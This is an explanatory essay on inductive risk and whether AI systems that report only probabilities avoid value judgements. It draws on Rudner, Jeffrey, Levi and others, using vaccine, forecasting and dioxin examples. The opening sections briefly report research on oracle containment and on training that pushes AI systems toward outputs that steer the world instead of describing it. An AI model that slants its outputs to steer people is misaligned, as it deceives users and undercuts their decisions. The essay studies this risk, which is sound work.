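# Inductive Risk and AI Systems That Report Only Probabilities

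## What it would mean for an AI to report only probabilities

A probability-only AI is a system whose only output is the probability that a given statement is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an explainer from LawZero, the nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, gives this example. For the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", the system outputs 0.05.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must make value judgements, because deciding whether evidence is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others. Some AI designs now give the machine the role that Jeffrey gave scientists. Whether such a machine escapes value judgements depends first on what "escapes" means, and then on how people build and use the machine.

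The 0.05 looks neutral because a farmer hoping for rain and a parade organiser dreading it can both use it, and neither learns from it what to want. The advice "move the parade indoors", by contrast, makes sense only on some view of how much a wet parade matters against the price of a hall. An organiser who is given only the probability has to weigh the two herself.

With weather forecasts, this is mostly a convenience. With AI systems more capable than people, the larger hope is that the machine will inform and humans will decide. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual ways of training AI, such as rewarding answers that human evaluators like, push systems towards outputs that steer the world instead of describing it. A system that only described the world would, if it worked, leave people to decide how to change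 it.

### From oracles to forecasting models

An AI system that only answers questions is called an oracle, a term that the Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the mailing-list post *Re: Passive AI* (2005), Bostrom said he had no settled opinion on the idea but explained its attraction. It seemed easier to him to specify the goal of answering a question within tight limits (he imagined five seconds of computing and a ten-page printout) than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would want. Before acting, people could also ask the oracle what would happen if they took various actions. Bostrom noted that whoever could ask the questions would be very powerful, and that the right to ask would need limits.

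Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) give a fuller treatment in *Thinking inside the box*. They review methods of controlling an oracle and find that even this narrow kind of AI is hard to make safe. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

A probability-only AI is narrower still, because a single number between 0 and 1 has much less room for plans and persuasion than ten printed pages. The newer proposals also approach safety differently. Bengio and colleagues describe the earlier work as trying to contain a superintelligence once it exists, whereas they want to train the predictor so that it is highly unlikely to develop preferences at all. Their design, Scientist AI, is still a proposal.

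Language models have come to approximate a probability oracle, though nobody designed them as one. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts that the institute last collected in 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) describes a direct contest in which ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a lead far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by about 20 points. Most of the strongest AI forecasters are specialised systems, but *The AI Forecasting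 Agenda* (Alexander 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind.

People also ask these models for numbers on matters where nobody has a track record. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how probable it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same survey question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models' agreement more likely reflects their training data and developers' alignment choices than independent judgement. The 10% looks just like the answer about Montreal, but past winters give some check on the Montreal figure, and there are no comparable past cases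 for human extinction.

### The terms of the dispute

A value judgement is a judgement about what is good, bad, important or acceptable. One example is the judgement that relief from migraine is worth a one-in-a-thousand risk of liver damage. In this report, "value judgement" on its own means an ethical or social judgement, which is the kind in dispute.

Scientists also rely on epistemic values, which are standards for finding the truth, such as accuracy and consistency. A researcher applies another, simplicity, when she draws a simple curve through scattered data, accepting a slightly worse fit because she expects the curve to fit new data better. That is a judgement call too, but most philosophers think it harmless to objectivity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*. The philosopher Helen Longino disagrees, arguing that even standards like simplicity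 can introduce political values.

The value-free ideal is the view that ethical and social values should play no part in judging how well evidence supports a hypothesis. Under this ideal, a toxicologist who fears that a local factory will close must not let that fear affect how she classifies tissue samples from exposed rats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the ideal from the claim that scientists can meet it. This distinction matters for machines because someone might think that software could meet the ideal even if people can't. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) defend the ideal for people as well. In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, they argue that science can manage its risks of error by its own internal standards, and that bringing in social values would weaken the justification of its conclusions.

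Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on evidence that does not settle it. A laboratory takes this risk when it declares a drug safe after a trial too small to reveal a rare side effect. Accepting a hypothesis here means treating it as established rather than giving it a probability. An AI that reports only probabilities accepts no hypotheses in this sense, which is much of its appeal.

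People usually read the 0.05 probability of rain on 1 January 2030 as a degree of belief, or credence. Someone who is 80% confident of rain tomorrow, for example, has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The 0.05 cannot be the share of such days on which it rains, because there will be only one 1 January 2030. The credence reading does not require a machine to believe anything. The machine's output only has to work as a degree of belief does for a person, by obeying the rules of probability and changing with the evidence.

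Probabilities are well calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% prove true. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. When the channel gave a 20% chance of precipitation for the same day, precipitation followed only 5.5% of the time, so those forecasts were badly calibrated. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. But calibration alone is not enough to make forecasts useful. Precipitation fell in about 21% of the periods in the study, so a forecaster who said "21%" every day would have been well calibrated overall but no help to anyone choosing a day for a picnic.

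A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts with before taking the data into account. Suppose two reviewers examine the same trial of a drug, and both agree that its results are ten times as probable if the drug is harmful as they would be if it were harmless. The standard rule for updating, Bayes' theorem, can be put in terms of odds:

odds of harm after the data = odds of harm before the data × 10

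One reviewer began at even odds (a prior of 50%) and ends at 10 to 1, which is about 91%. The other began at 1 to 99 (a prior of 1%) and ends at 10 to 99, about 9%. Neither made an arithmetic mistake or overlooked any data. Priors can even affect whether evidence raises or lowers a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* points out that the two core rules of Bayesian reasoning do not by themselves determine whether seeing a hundred black ravens should make someone more confident that the next raven will be black. Some priors that obey the rules make them more confident, and others make them less confident. Philosophers disagree about whether reason further limits which priors are acceptable.

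Finally, the threshold is the probability at which a decision changes. A regulator who withdraws drugs once the probability of harm passes 50% would withdraw the drug on the first reviewer's figure but not on the second's. With a threshold of 5%, the regulator would withdraw it on either figure. Thresholds depend on the stakes, so someone may sensibly leave the umbrella at home when there is a 20% chance of drizzle but take shelter when there is the same chance of a violent storm.

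### Three claims in one word

"The machine escapes value judgements" can mean at least three different things.

Reporting only probabilities may mean that the machine has no preferences about outcomes. This is the disinterest claim, named after the word Bengio and colleagues use for a predictor with no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. A disinterested system would not inflate the Montreal figure to keep people at home.

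The independence claim is that the probabilities do not depend on anyone's ethical or social values. This is a stronger condition than honesty as Bengio and colleagues define it. They call a predictor honest when the prior, the class of models and the data fix its outputs, with no influence from any preference about the answer's effects. A system can meet that definition even if ethical or social values led its builders to choose that prior and those data.

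The division-of-labour claim is that using the machine does not shift any value-laden decision away from the people entitled to make it. This claim concerns the institution as much as the software, so inspecting the software alone could not establish it.

One of these claims can be true of a system while another is false. Suppose a housing agency buys a formula that gives the probability that an applicant will fall behind on rent. The formula is a few lines of arithmetic and has no interests, so the disinterest claim holds. But its designers cared more about landlords' losses than about families turned away, so they chose a prior that leans towards default wherever records are sparse, which makes the independence claim false. And if the agency's software rejects everyone above 30% because the vendor shipped it with that setting, the vendor has made a decision about acceptable risk that belonged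 to the agency, or perhaps to the voters behind it, and a better prior would not correct that.

### Where values might get in

Values can enter a probability-only AI's work in four places: the question, the model, the threshold and salience. The oldest debate about values in science offers a rough guide to these, distinguishing between choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis and applying the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers grant that values affect the first and last stages. They disagree about the middle two. For a probability-only AI, the first and last stages matter as well because of the division-of-labour claim. Even where everyone agrees that a choice involves values, it remains open whether the right people are making it.

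Someone has to choose the question and its wording. Some words both describe and evaluate, such as the encyclopedia's example, "dangerous technology", and arguably "severe" in the survey question about AI. The choice is harder to see when it is made through a target variable, the measurable outcome that a system learns to predict. This outcome is often a stand-in for what people care about. Arrests, for instance, may stand in for crimes. Philosophical argument can show that a stand-in differs from the real thing, but finding out whom the difference harms requires records of systems in use.

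The model includes the prior, the data and the training procedure. When data are scarce, the choice of prior affects the answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this choice may then carry social values. Whether it must do so is a philosophical question. Mathematics bears on the related question of which training procedures reward a predictor only for accuracy and which also reward it for influencing events to match its forecasts. Neither answer would show how existing language models behave, which has to be tested by varying the wording or setting of a question while holding the evidence fixed, and measuring whether the reported probability changes.

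Strictly speaking, an AI that reports only probabilities contains no threshold, since it makes no decisions. In practice, the systems that produce or use those probabilities tend to contain thresholds. Bickel and Kim found that The Weather Channel used 29% as the cutoff for a "dry" forecast, and that the software human forecasters used to adjust the probabilities appeared to treat all those below the cutoff as nearly equivalent. A cutoff for choosing words had apparently affected the numbers. Scientist AI also has a cutoff, declining to answer when the predicted risk of harm from answering exceeds a level that someone has chosen. Rudner and Jeffrey disagree about who should set such levels, and documents that describe a particular design can show who actually does.

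Salience is how strongly a piece of information draws attention compared with other information that could have been given. A patient who reads only "5% chance of serious side effects" may refuse a treatment she would have accepted if the screen had also shown a 60% chance of recovery. This can happen even when both figures are perfectly calibrated. It takes experiments to find out how much people's decisions depend on which figures they happen to see.

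## The argument from the cost of error, and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner's argument concerns how probable a hypothesis must be before a scientist may accept it. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) first set aside some easier arguments for his conclusion. One was that scientists choose which problems to study, but Rudner thought his opponents could call this choice pre-scientific because it comes before scientific method begins. Another was that scientists bring their likes and dislikes into the laboratory, but he thought his opponents could call this bias a failing that a perfect scientist would not have. He wanted a value judgement that even a perfect scientist could not avoid, and he thought he had found it in the act of accepting a hypothesis.

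### Rudner's premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists, in their capacity as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. Therefore scientists, in their capacity as scientists, make value judgements.

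Rudner's main example is the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of some toxic ingredient. If this is false, accepting it could kill people, so we would want to be very sure of it first. We would settle for much less certainty that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects, because at worst some customers would return their belts. A sensible inspector could therefore pass the buckles and hold back the drug even if the evidence were equally strong in both cases.

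Statisticians had already built a choice of this kind into their tests. Before testing a hypothesis, they pick a significance level, which is the chance they are willing to take of rejecting the hypothesis if it is true. The usual levels at the time were 5%, 1% and 0.3%, and Rudner quoted a textbook's admission that there is "nothing sacred" about them. He also wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had been that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was sure enough.

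Rudner's claim is about what accepting a hypothesis involves, and he left it to psychologists and sociologists to find out what scientists are thinking when they accept one. A chemist who uses the 5% level out of habit has still settled for a certain rate of error, without asking whether it is the right one. He thought this inattention made science less objective, and he wanted scientists to be explicit about their value judgements.

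Rudner credited the idea to earlier writers, including the philosopher C. West Churchman and the statistician Abraham Wald. In his reply, Jeffrey names Churchman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite alongside Rudner, and traces the line of thought to Wald's work on statistical decisions. The philosopher Carl Hempel later introduced the term "inductive risk".

### One vaccine, two users

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, granted that if the scientist's job is to accept and reject hypotheses, then scientists must make value judgements. But he thought no scientist could make those judgements well, and concluded that accepting hypotheses cannot be the scientist's job.

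Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine. A laboratory tests a sample, finds no active virus, and estimates the probability that the whole batch is clean. On Rudner's view, whether that probability is high enough to accept the hypothesis "This vaccine is free from active polio virus" depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey asked how the laboratory could know this when the hypothesis does not specify what the vaccine is for. It might be for children or for pet monkeys, and a probability high enough for monkeys could be too low for children.

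Suppose the laboratory gives a single verdict, and a physician and a veterinarian both rely on it. If the laboratory used a standard suited to monkeys, the physician may inject children with vaccine that she should have refused, while a standard suited to children may lead the veterinarian to throw away vaccine that he should have used. Jeffrey pointed out that the strictest standard gives the wrong answer for everyone with less at stake. A single probability serves both users, because each can compare it with their own threshold. Jeffrey also allowed that the scientist could make a separate decision for each user. A scientist who does that has become an adviser to both and needs to know what each of them cares about.

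Jeffrey thought Rudner had missed this difficulty because his examples come from industrial quality control, where the product's use is known. Scientific laws have no such obvious use. An engineer might rely on the same law of electrodynamics for a toy motor and for a pacemaker, and the cost of error would differ between them. Jeffrey therefore considered it meaningless to speak of *the* cost of wrongly accepting a law.

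An AI system that answers millions of people is often in the laboratory's position, because it has no way of knowing what a particular answer will be used for.

### Deriving the threshold

One objection to Jeffrey is that acting on a hypothesis means treating it as certain. On this view, a physician who gives the injection has accepted that the vaccine is clean, whatever she says about probabilities. Jeffrey replies that a person can take an all-or-nothing action without being certain. A skater on a frozen lake must either trust the ice with his whole weight or stay off it. A gambler at a racetrack must likewise take or leave odds that someone else has fixed, yet nobody supposes he is certain that his horse will win. He bets because the odds are good enough, given how likely he thinks a win is.

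The same reasoning gives the physician a threshold. She can use the lot or discard it. Let P be the probability that the lot is contaminated, C_harm the cost of using a contaminated lot, and C_waste the cost of discarding a clean one. Using a clean lot and discarding a contaminated one are the right decisions, so count their cost as zero. Then:

expected cost of using the lot = P × C_harm

expected cost of discarding it = (1 − P) × C_waste

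She should discard the lot when using it has the higher expected cost, which is when P × C_harm > (1 − P) × C_waste. Moving the terms that contain P to one side gives:

discard when P > C_waste / (C_waste + C_harm)

The right-hand side is the threshold. This is a simple case of what Jeffrey calls the Bayes criterion, which is to choose the action with the greatest expected value. Only the ratio between the two losses matters, so the physician has to say how much worse a case of polio is than a wasted lot, but she does not have to give the case a dollar value.

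Jeffrey gives no figures for the vaccine. Suppose that infecting children is 999 times as bad as wasting a clean lot, and that infecting monkeys is 19 times as bad. The physician's threshold is then 1/(1 + 999), or 0.001, and the veterinarian's is 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05. Suppose also that the laboratory reports a 0.01 probability of contamination. The expected losses below are measured in wasted clean lots.

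| User | Harm to waste | Threshold | Expected cost of using | Expected cost of discarding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 999:1 | 0.001 | 9.99 | 0.99 | Discard |
| Veterinarian | 19:1 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.99 | Use |

The physician discards the lot and the veterinarian uses it, although they agree completely about the evidence and neither has made a mistake. If the laboratory had announced only "clean", a physician who trusted the report would have faced an expected loss of 9.99 instead of 0.99. If it had announced "contaminated", the veterinarian's expected loss would have been 0.99 instead of 0.19.

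The physician can also start from the reported probability P and calculate the ratio of harm to waste at which the two options are equally good. That ratio is (1 − P)/P, which is 99 when P is 0.01. So she only needed to judge that infecting children is more than 99 times as bad as wasting a lot, without settling on 999. Most people could make that judgment without hesitation.

### The difficulties Jeffrey admitted

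Jeffrey listed several difficulties with his own view. The view needs a good theory of how evidence determines a probability, and even with such a theory, scientists would find it very hard to apply. It also looks nothing like science as most people know it, since textbooks on electrodynamics present Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities attached. Rudner had already objected that stating a probability is itself accepting a hypothesis about that probability, and Jeffrey counted this objection among the weightiest. He conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to his own theory, but he did not think they could rescue the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

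Some of these difficulties are smaller for a machine. Software does not need to resemble a textbook, and language models will give a probability for almost any statement, which removes part of the practical obstacle. But there may still be no good theory behind those probabilities.

Many statisticians in the 1950s thought that there was often no justified probability to report. Wald offered them the minimax rule, which needs no prior probabilities. The scientist works out how badly each procedure could do and picks the one whose worst case is least bad. Jeffrey found the rule too pessimistic, because it amounts to assuming that the world is arranged to bring about what each experimenter fears. He admitted that great caution is sometimes wise, though he had no account of when. But his main point holds even if the minimax rule is a good one. A scientist cannot say how bad the worst case is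 without knowing whether the vaccine is for children or for monkeys, so the rule can also lead the physician and the veterinarian to accept different hypotheses.

### Levi on believing and acting

The philosopher Isaac Levi also wanted to keep ethical values out of the assessment of evidence, but he thought Jeffrey had given up too much. Levi held that scientists do accept hypotheses, and he compared Jeffrey's way of avoiding Rudner's conclusion to "crashing into Scylla to avoid Charybdis". The remark comes from a 1960 paper, which *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) explains and partly defends.

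Levi replied that deciding what to believe is different from deciding how to act, and that Rudner confuses the two in his third premise. Someone can accept that the universe is expanding without having any plan that depends on it. A mistake would then have no practical consequences to judge ethically. Audi applies the distinction to Rudner's drug. A scientist might accept that the drug is not toxic, but still intend to test it further and refuse to support its general use.

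A scientist who accepts hypotheses on incomplete evidence still needs a standard for doing so. Levi thought the aims of inquiry could supply one. Inquirers want both to avoid error and to gain information, and these aims conflict because the only sure way to avoid error is to conclude nothing. Seidenfeld explains in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* how Levi made this trade-off exact in his 1967 book *Gambling with Truth*. The investigator lists the k possible answers to a question and chooses a degree of boldness, b, between 0 and 1. She then rejects every answer whose probability is below b/k and accepts that one of the rest is true.

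Suppose a health inspector is looking for the cause of food poisoning at a restaurant. She gives the chicken a probability of 0.60, the salad 0.22, the rice 0.13 and the water 0.05. With a boldness of 1, her cutoff is 1/4, or 0.25, so she rules out everything except the chicken and concludes that it caused the poisoning. With a boldness of 0.5, the cutoff is 0.125, and she rules out only the water. With a boldness of 0.1, she rules out nothing and suspends judgement.

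Choosing a degree of boldness is a value judgement, but Levi regarded it as an epistemic one, about how much risk of error a gain in information is worth, not about the health of the restaurant's customers.

It is hard, though, to keep the risk to customers separate from the inspector's choice of what to believe. In Levi's later work, as Seidenfeld describes it, someone who fully believes a statement no longer treats its falsehood as a serious possibility, in practical decisions as well as theoretical ones. If the bold inspector fully believes that the chicken was to blame, she has no reason to keep the salad off the menu, even though she had given the salad a 0.22 probability of being the cause. Her boldness about what to believe has then put people at risk. Levi did allow that people can revise their full beliefs, but that helps only if something prompts the inspector to reconsider before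 the salad is served again.

Audi avoids the problem with a weaker notion of acceptance. His scientist can accept a hypothesis while believing that the evidence only just supports it, and so decline to risk anything on it. This seems a better description of how careful people think. But the scientist's belief about how strong the evidence is plays mostly the same role as the probability in Jeffrey's scheme. The physician could do without knowing whether the scientist accepts the hypothesis, as long as she knows how strong he thinks the evidence is.

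Fixed cutoffs for acceptance also lead to the lottery paradox, which Audi mentions. Suppose a scientist accepts everything with a probability of at least 0.999. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, she must accept that each ticket will lose, while also accepting that one will win. Someone who only reports that each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing does not contradict herself.

### Responsibility for foreseeable errors

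Jeffrey and Levi both leave the practical consequences of error outside the assessment of evidence. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that scientists have no right to ignore these consequences. We blame reckless drivers for risks they should have thought about, even if they meant no harm. We also expect people to adjust their standards to the stakes. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because missing a real one is much worse. Courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

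According to Douglas, scientists could claim an exemption on only two grounds. The first is that the search for truth outweighs everything else. Society evidently disagrees, since it restricts experiments on people and has cancelled expensive projects such as the Superconducting Super Collider. The second is that somebody else could consider the consequences for them. That person would have to follow the research at every stage, with the power to change it, and would still miss dangers that only specialists can see. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, several physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was negligible. Few people outside Los Alamos could have thought of the danger or ruled it out.

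In Douglas's view, values help determine how much evidence to demand before making a claim, but they should not replace evidence. A factory owner's wish that dioxin were harmless is no reason to believe that it is.

This argument is convincing against a laboratory that announces "clean" without asking who will use the vaccine, but much less so against Jeffrey. A laboratory that tells the physician there is a 1% chance of contamination is not being reckless, because it has given her what she needs to weigh the consequences, and she knows her patients better than the laboratory does. To answer Jeffrey, Douglas also has to show that scientists make ethical judgments in arriving at the 1%. She does argue this, but those judgments concern the model and the data, and the physician could still set the threshold.

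The laboratory is still responsible for how it reports its number. If the staff know that a clinic treats anything under 5% as safe, they can foresee the danger of sending it only "1%", even if the figure is accurate.

Audi describes a lake scientist who has enough evidence for her own purposes but not enough for an official deciding whether to treat an algal bloom. He argues that as a scientist she can judge the evidence without regard to the official's needs, but as a person with moral obligations she should help him get more information if she can. Unlike the scientist, a probability-only AI has no moral obligations outside its role, so the people who build or run it have to make sure the official gets any warning or further tests he needs.

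### From accepting to asserting

A hypothesis that a scientist accepts in private does little harm until she asserts it or acts on it. Some philosophers have therefore applied the argument to asserting hypotheses rather than accepting them. They ask how sure a scientist has to be before she tells people that a vaccine is clean.

In 2015 the philosopher Stephen John argued that this is the best way to understand inductive risk, and that the scientist's audience matters a great deal. An adviser who knows her client can adjust her standard of evidence to the client's needs. If a veterinarian asks her about vaccine for monkeys, she can apply a standard suited to monkeys. A scientist who addresses the public cannot adjust to all her listeners, because they have very different things at stake. John thinks she should then keep to a fixed, high standard of evidence, whatever the consequences of error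 in the case at hand.

One advantage of a fixed standard of evidence is that people can rely on scientists whose values they do not share or even know. John's case study is research on neonicotinoids, pesticides that many people suspect of harming bees. Suppose scientists lowered their standard of evidence whenever they thought a danger was especially grave. A farmer who heard them say "This pesticide harms bees" could not tell how far the statement reflected the evidence and how far their concern for bees. If he did not share that concern, he would have a reason to ignore them.

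The drawback is the one Jeffrey identified. If laboratories call a lot clean only when the probability of contamination is below 0.001, they will not call a lot clean at 0.01, and the veterinarian may never learn that he could safely have used it. The case for fixed standards is also partly ethical, since it depends on how scientists ought to treat a divided public. People still make a value judgement under John's proposal, but only once, when they adopt the rule, rather than for every statement. Developers of language models make a similar choice when they decide how heavily to penalise a wrong answer relative to "I don't know".

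Like a fixed standard, a stated probability such as "a 1% chance of contamination" means the same thing to everybody, but the veterinarian can still use it. So as a rule for speaking to the public, Jeffrey's proposal looks better than a strict standard for flat statements, at least where listeners know what to do with a number.

### A recent defence of Jeffrey and Levi

Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that philosophers have overrated Rudner's argument, because Douglas and others have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Levi. Henschen does not choose between the two replies, which cannot both be right, since Jeffrey denies that scientists should accept hypotheses and Levi holds that they should. But Rudner's conclusion remains unproved as long as either reply might be right.

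To answer the charge of irresponsibility, Henschen takes up a proposal by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. On this proposal, seismologists who are 95% sure that no major earthquake will strike a town in the next few days should tell residents to leave if the residents think that being at home in an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad as leaving for nothing. They should not sound the all-clear. This is the vaccine calculation in reverse, since a 5% chance of an earthquake gives a ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19. The seismologists consider the consequences and explain how the probability bears on them, and the residents decide how bad each outcome would be.

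Henschen uses the discovery of the Higgs boson to defend Levi. Before claiming the discovery, physicists required a signal so strong that chance alone would produce it less than once in three million tries. One reason was that they had searched in many places, which made some impressive flukes likely. Their statistical models might also have been slightly wrong, and a false discovery would have misdirected later research. These are judgements about how much harm a mistake would do, but the harm would be to physics, and Henschen does not count them as value judgements in Rudner's sense.

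Henschen thinks toxicologists can reason in the same way about whether dioxin causes cancer. He builds on Levi (1962), who argued in *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* that scientists can use standard statistical tests without treating acceptance as a kind of action. The toxicologist guards above all against announcing a causal link that does not exist, because other scientists would waste years looking for its mechanism. If her evidence falls short, she suspends judgement rather than concluding that dioxin is safe, and leaves the authorities to decide what to do.

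The Higgs boson example is persuasive largely because nobody's health depended on the answer. Suspending judgement about dioxin can have a practical effect. A standard that guards mainly against false alarms will tend to keep a chemical in use where the law allows it until someone has shown that it is harmful. Henschen replies that the authorities, not the scientists, are responsible for this effect, and that the same caution sometimes protects the public. A scientist testing a new antidepressant, for example, would start by assuming that its benefits do not outweigh its risks, and would demand strong evidence before saying otherwise.

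Both points are fair, but a regulator who hears only that a link between dioxin and cancer is "not established" cannot tell whether the scientists would put its probability at 40% or at 2%, and she might reasonably ban the chemical at 40% and allow it at 2%. Levi's reply may well describe how scientists can pursue the truth for its own sake, but Jeffrey's is more useful to people who have to act on the results.

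### What passes to the user

Jeffrey's reply requires that the laboratory can reach a justified probability without making ethical judgements, and that the people who receive the probability can use it. If both conditions hold, the user, rather than the laboratory, sets the threshold. The value judgement that Rudner identified is still necessary, but the physician makes it for the children and the veterinarian makes it for the monkeys.

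The probability also has to be accurate in the range that matters to the user. If the laboratory reports "under 5%", the veterinarian can make his decision, but the physician has learned almost nothing, because she needs to know whether the figure is above or below 0.001. Checking probabilities that small takes many cases. If each lot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contamination, an inspector would expect to examine a thousand lots to find one that is contaminated, and would need many thousands to distinguish a rate of 0.001 from a rate of 0.002. An AI system might therefore have an excellent record on 5% chances but no useful record on 0.1% chances, and the users who depend most on very small probabilities tend to be those for whom a mistake would be worst.

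The user may not be the person who ought to decide. In the vaccine example, the physician decides how much worse an infection is than a wasted lot, although the children run the risk and a health service may pay for the waste. The children's parents might weigh these harms differently. Jeffrey's reasons for taking the decision away from the laboratory do not establish whether the physician, the parents or the health service should make it.

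## Whether assigning a probability already requires a value judgement

A laboratory that reports a 1% chance of contamination lets the physician decide how much risk to accept, but its report could still be wrong. Rudner thought this defeated the proposal Jeffrey would make three years later, that scientists should only assign probabilities. He argued that to determine that the probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p. If accepting a hypothesis takes a judgement about how bad a mistake would be, then a scientist who says "this vaccine is 99% likely to be clean" instead of "this vaccine is clean" still has to make such a judgement, and the same would be true of a machine that outputs 0.99.

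### Rudner's regress

Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses, whether about vaccines or about probabilities. His answer relies on the difference between having a degree of belief and accepting a claim about it. If the longest odds a skater would offer on the ice being thick enough are 4 to 1, her degree of belief that it is thick enough is about 0.8, even if she has never wondered what her degree of belief is. She does not have to accept "My degree of belief is 0.8" to have that degree of belief, just as nobody has to accept "I am 170 centimetres tall" to be that tall.

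This seems right about belief, but a laboratory also publishes its number, and a technician may have misplaced a decimal point. Suppose the laboratory adds that it is 95% sure of the 1% figure. Someone can then ask how sure it is of the 95%, and so on without end. Henschen thinks a vicious regress of this kind is unlikely. Uygun Tunç and Tunç agree, at least about random error. They argue that in a well-run study, statistical theory puts fairly tight bounds on the first probability, so the series can stop there. Their 2025 paper also counts Jeffrey's objection among the standard objections to Rudner, and holds that most of these still stand.

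Rudner's side also faces a regress. In *The scope of inductive risk*, Magnus (2021) imagines a philosopher who glances at a lamp and believes that it is on. If he first had to weigh the consequences of error, he would need beliefs about those consequences, and before forming them he would have to weigh the consequences of being wrong about them too. Nobody could believe anything under this rule. Magnus concludes that weighing the consequences of error is a standard for assessing beliefs, and that people need not do it each time they form one.

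The regress leaves only a decision about when to stop checking. A laboratory should recheck its work more often for a children's vaccine than for a batch of belt buckles because the stakes are higher. That judgement about stakes determines when the laboratory reports a probability, but not what the probability is. A consistent reasoner cannot expect another check to raise her probability on average, because if she did, she should have raised it already.

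A more serious difficulty, which Jeffrey raised in a footnote, concerns how a probability is calculated. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had hoped to make the probability of a hypothesis on given evidence a matter of logic. If he had succeeded completely, a scientist would only have to calculate it. But the calculation needs a confirmation function, a rule that takes a hypothesis and some evidence and returns a probability. There are many such rules, and Carnap described choosing one as a practical decision. Jeffrey conceded that Rudner's difficulty might return in this choice.

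One family of Carnap's rules shows how much can depend on the choice. For vaccine lots that are either clean or contaminated, the rules say:

probability that the next lot is contaminated = (contaminated lots so far + λ/2) / (all lots so far + λ)

The number λ sets how slowly the probability changes with new evidence. After 100 clean lots in a row, a λ of 2 gives a probability of 1/102, or about 0.01, that the next lot is contaminated, and a λ of 10 gives 5/110, or about 0.045. Both are below the veterinarian's threshold of 0.05, so he can use the next lot with either value of λ. The physician's threshold is 0.001. Even after 1,000 clean lots, a λ of 2 gives 0.000998 and a λ of 10 gives 0.00495, so she should use the next lot if λ is 2 and discard it if λ is 10.

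Choosing λ does not have to involve an ethical value judgement. A statistician could pick the value that has predicted best in similar factories. But she could also pick 10 because the vaccine is for children, and no one could tell that from the formula. So Jeffrey's footnote shows that ethical values can influence a probability, but not that they must. They can have the most influence when users need very small probabilities, because it then takes a great deal of data to make the choice of rule irrelevant.

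### Classifying the data

Researchers have to decide what the data are before they can calculate a probability. Douglas illustrates this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* with research on dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants. In 1978 the toxicologist Richard Kociba and colleagues at Dow Chemical published the first long-term study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. They dosed rats for two years and then examined their organs. The female rats' livers became central to how regulators set dioxin limits.

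Pathologists have read those liver slides at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The 1990 panel had a new classification system meant to make the job clearer, but its seven pathologists still could not agree, so they decided slides by majority vote. Their reading led Maine to relax its regulation.

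Douglas argues that a pathologist examining the livers of rats given dioxin has to err toward either benign or malignant on borderline slides. If she calls them all benign, she will miss some cancers and dioxin will look safer than it is. If she calls them all malignant, industry may pay for unnecessary regulation. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would help if borderline slides were spread evenly across the dose groups. But most came from rats given the higher doses, and the pathologists could identify those rats by the visible damage to their livers.

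Henschen replies that the pathologist can report bounds. Suppose that out of 50 rats at one dose, 10 have clear tumours and another 10 are borderline. The tumour rate is then between 20% and 40%, and she can report both figures without deciding whether the borderline cases are tumours. He adds that the risks of error at each stage of a study contribute to the total risk that its conclusion is wrong, so the people who use the conclusion can take them into account.

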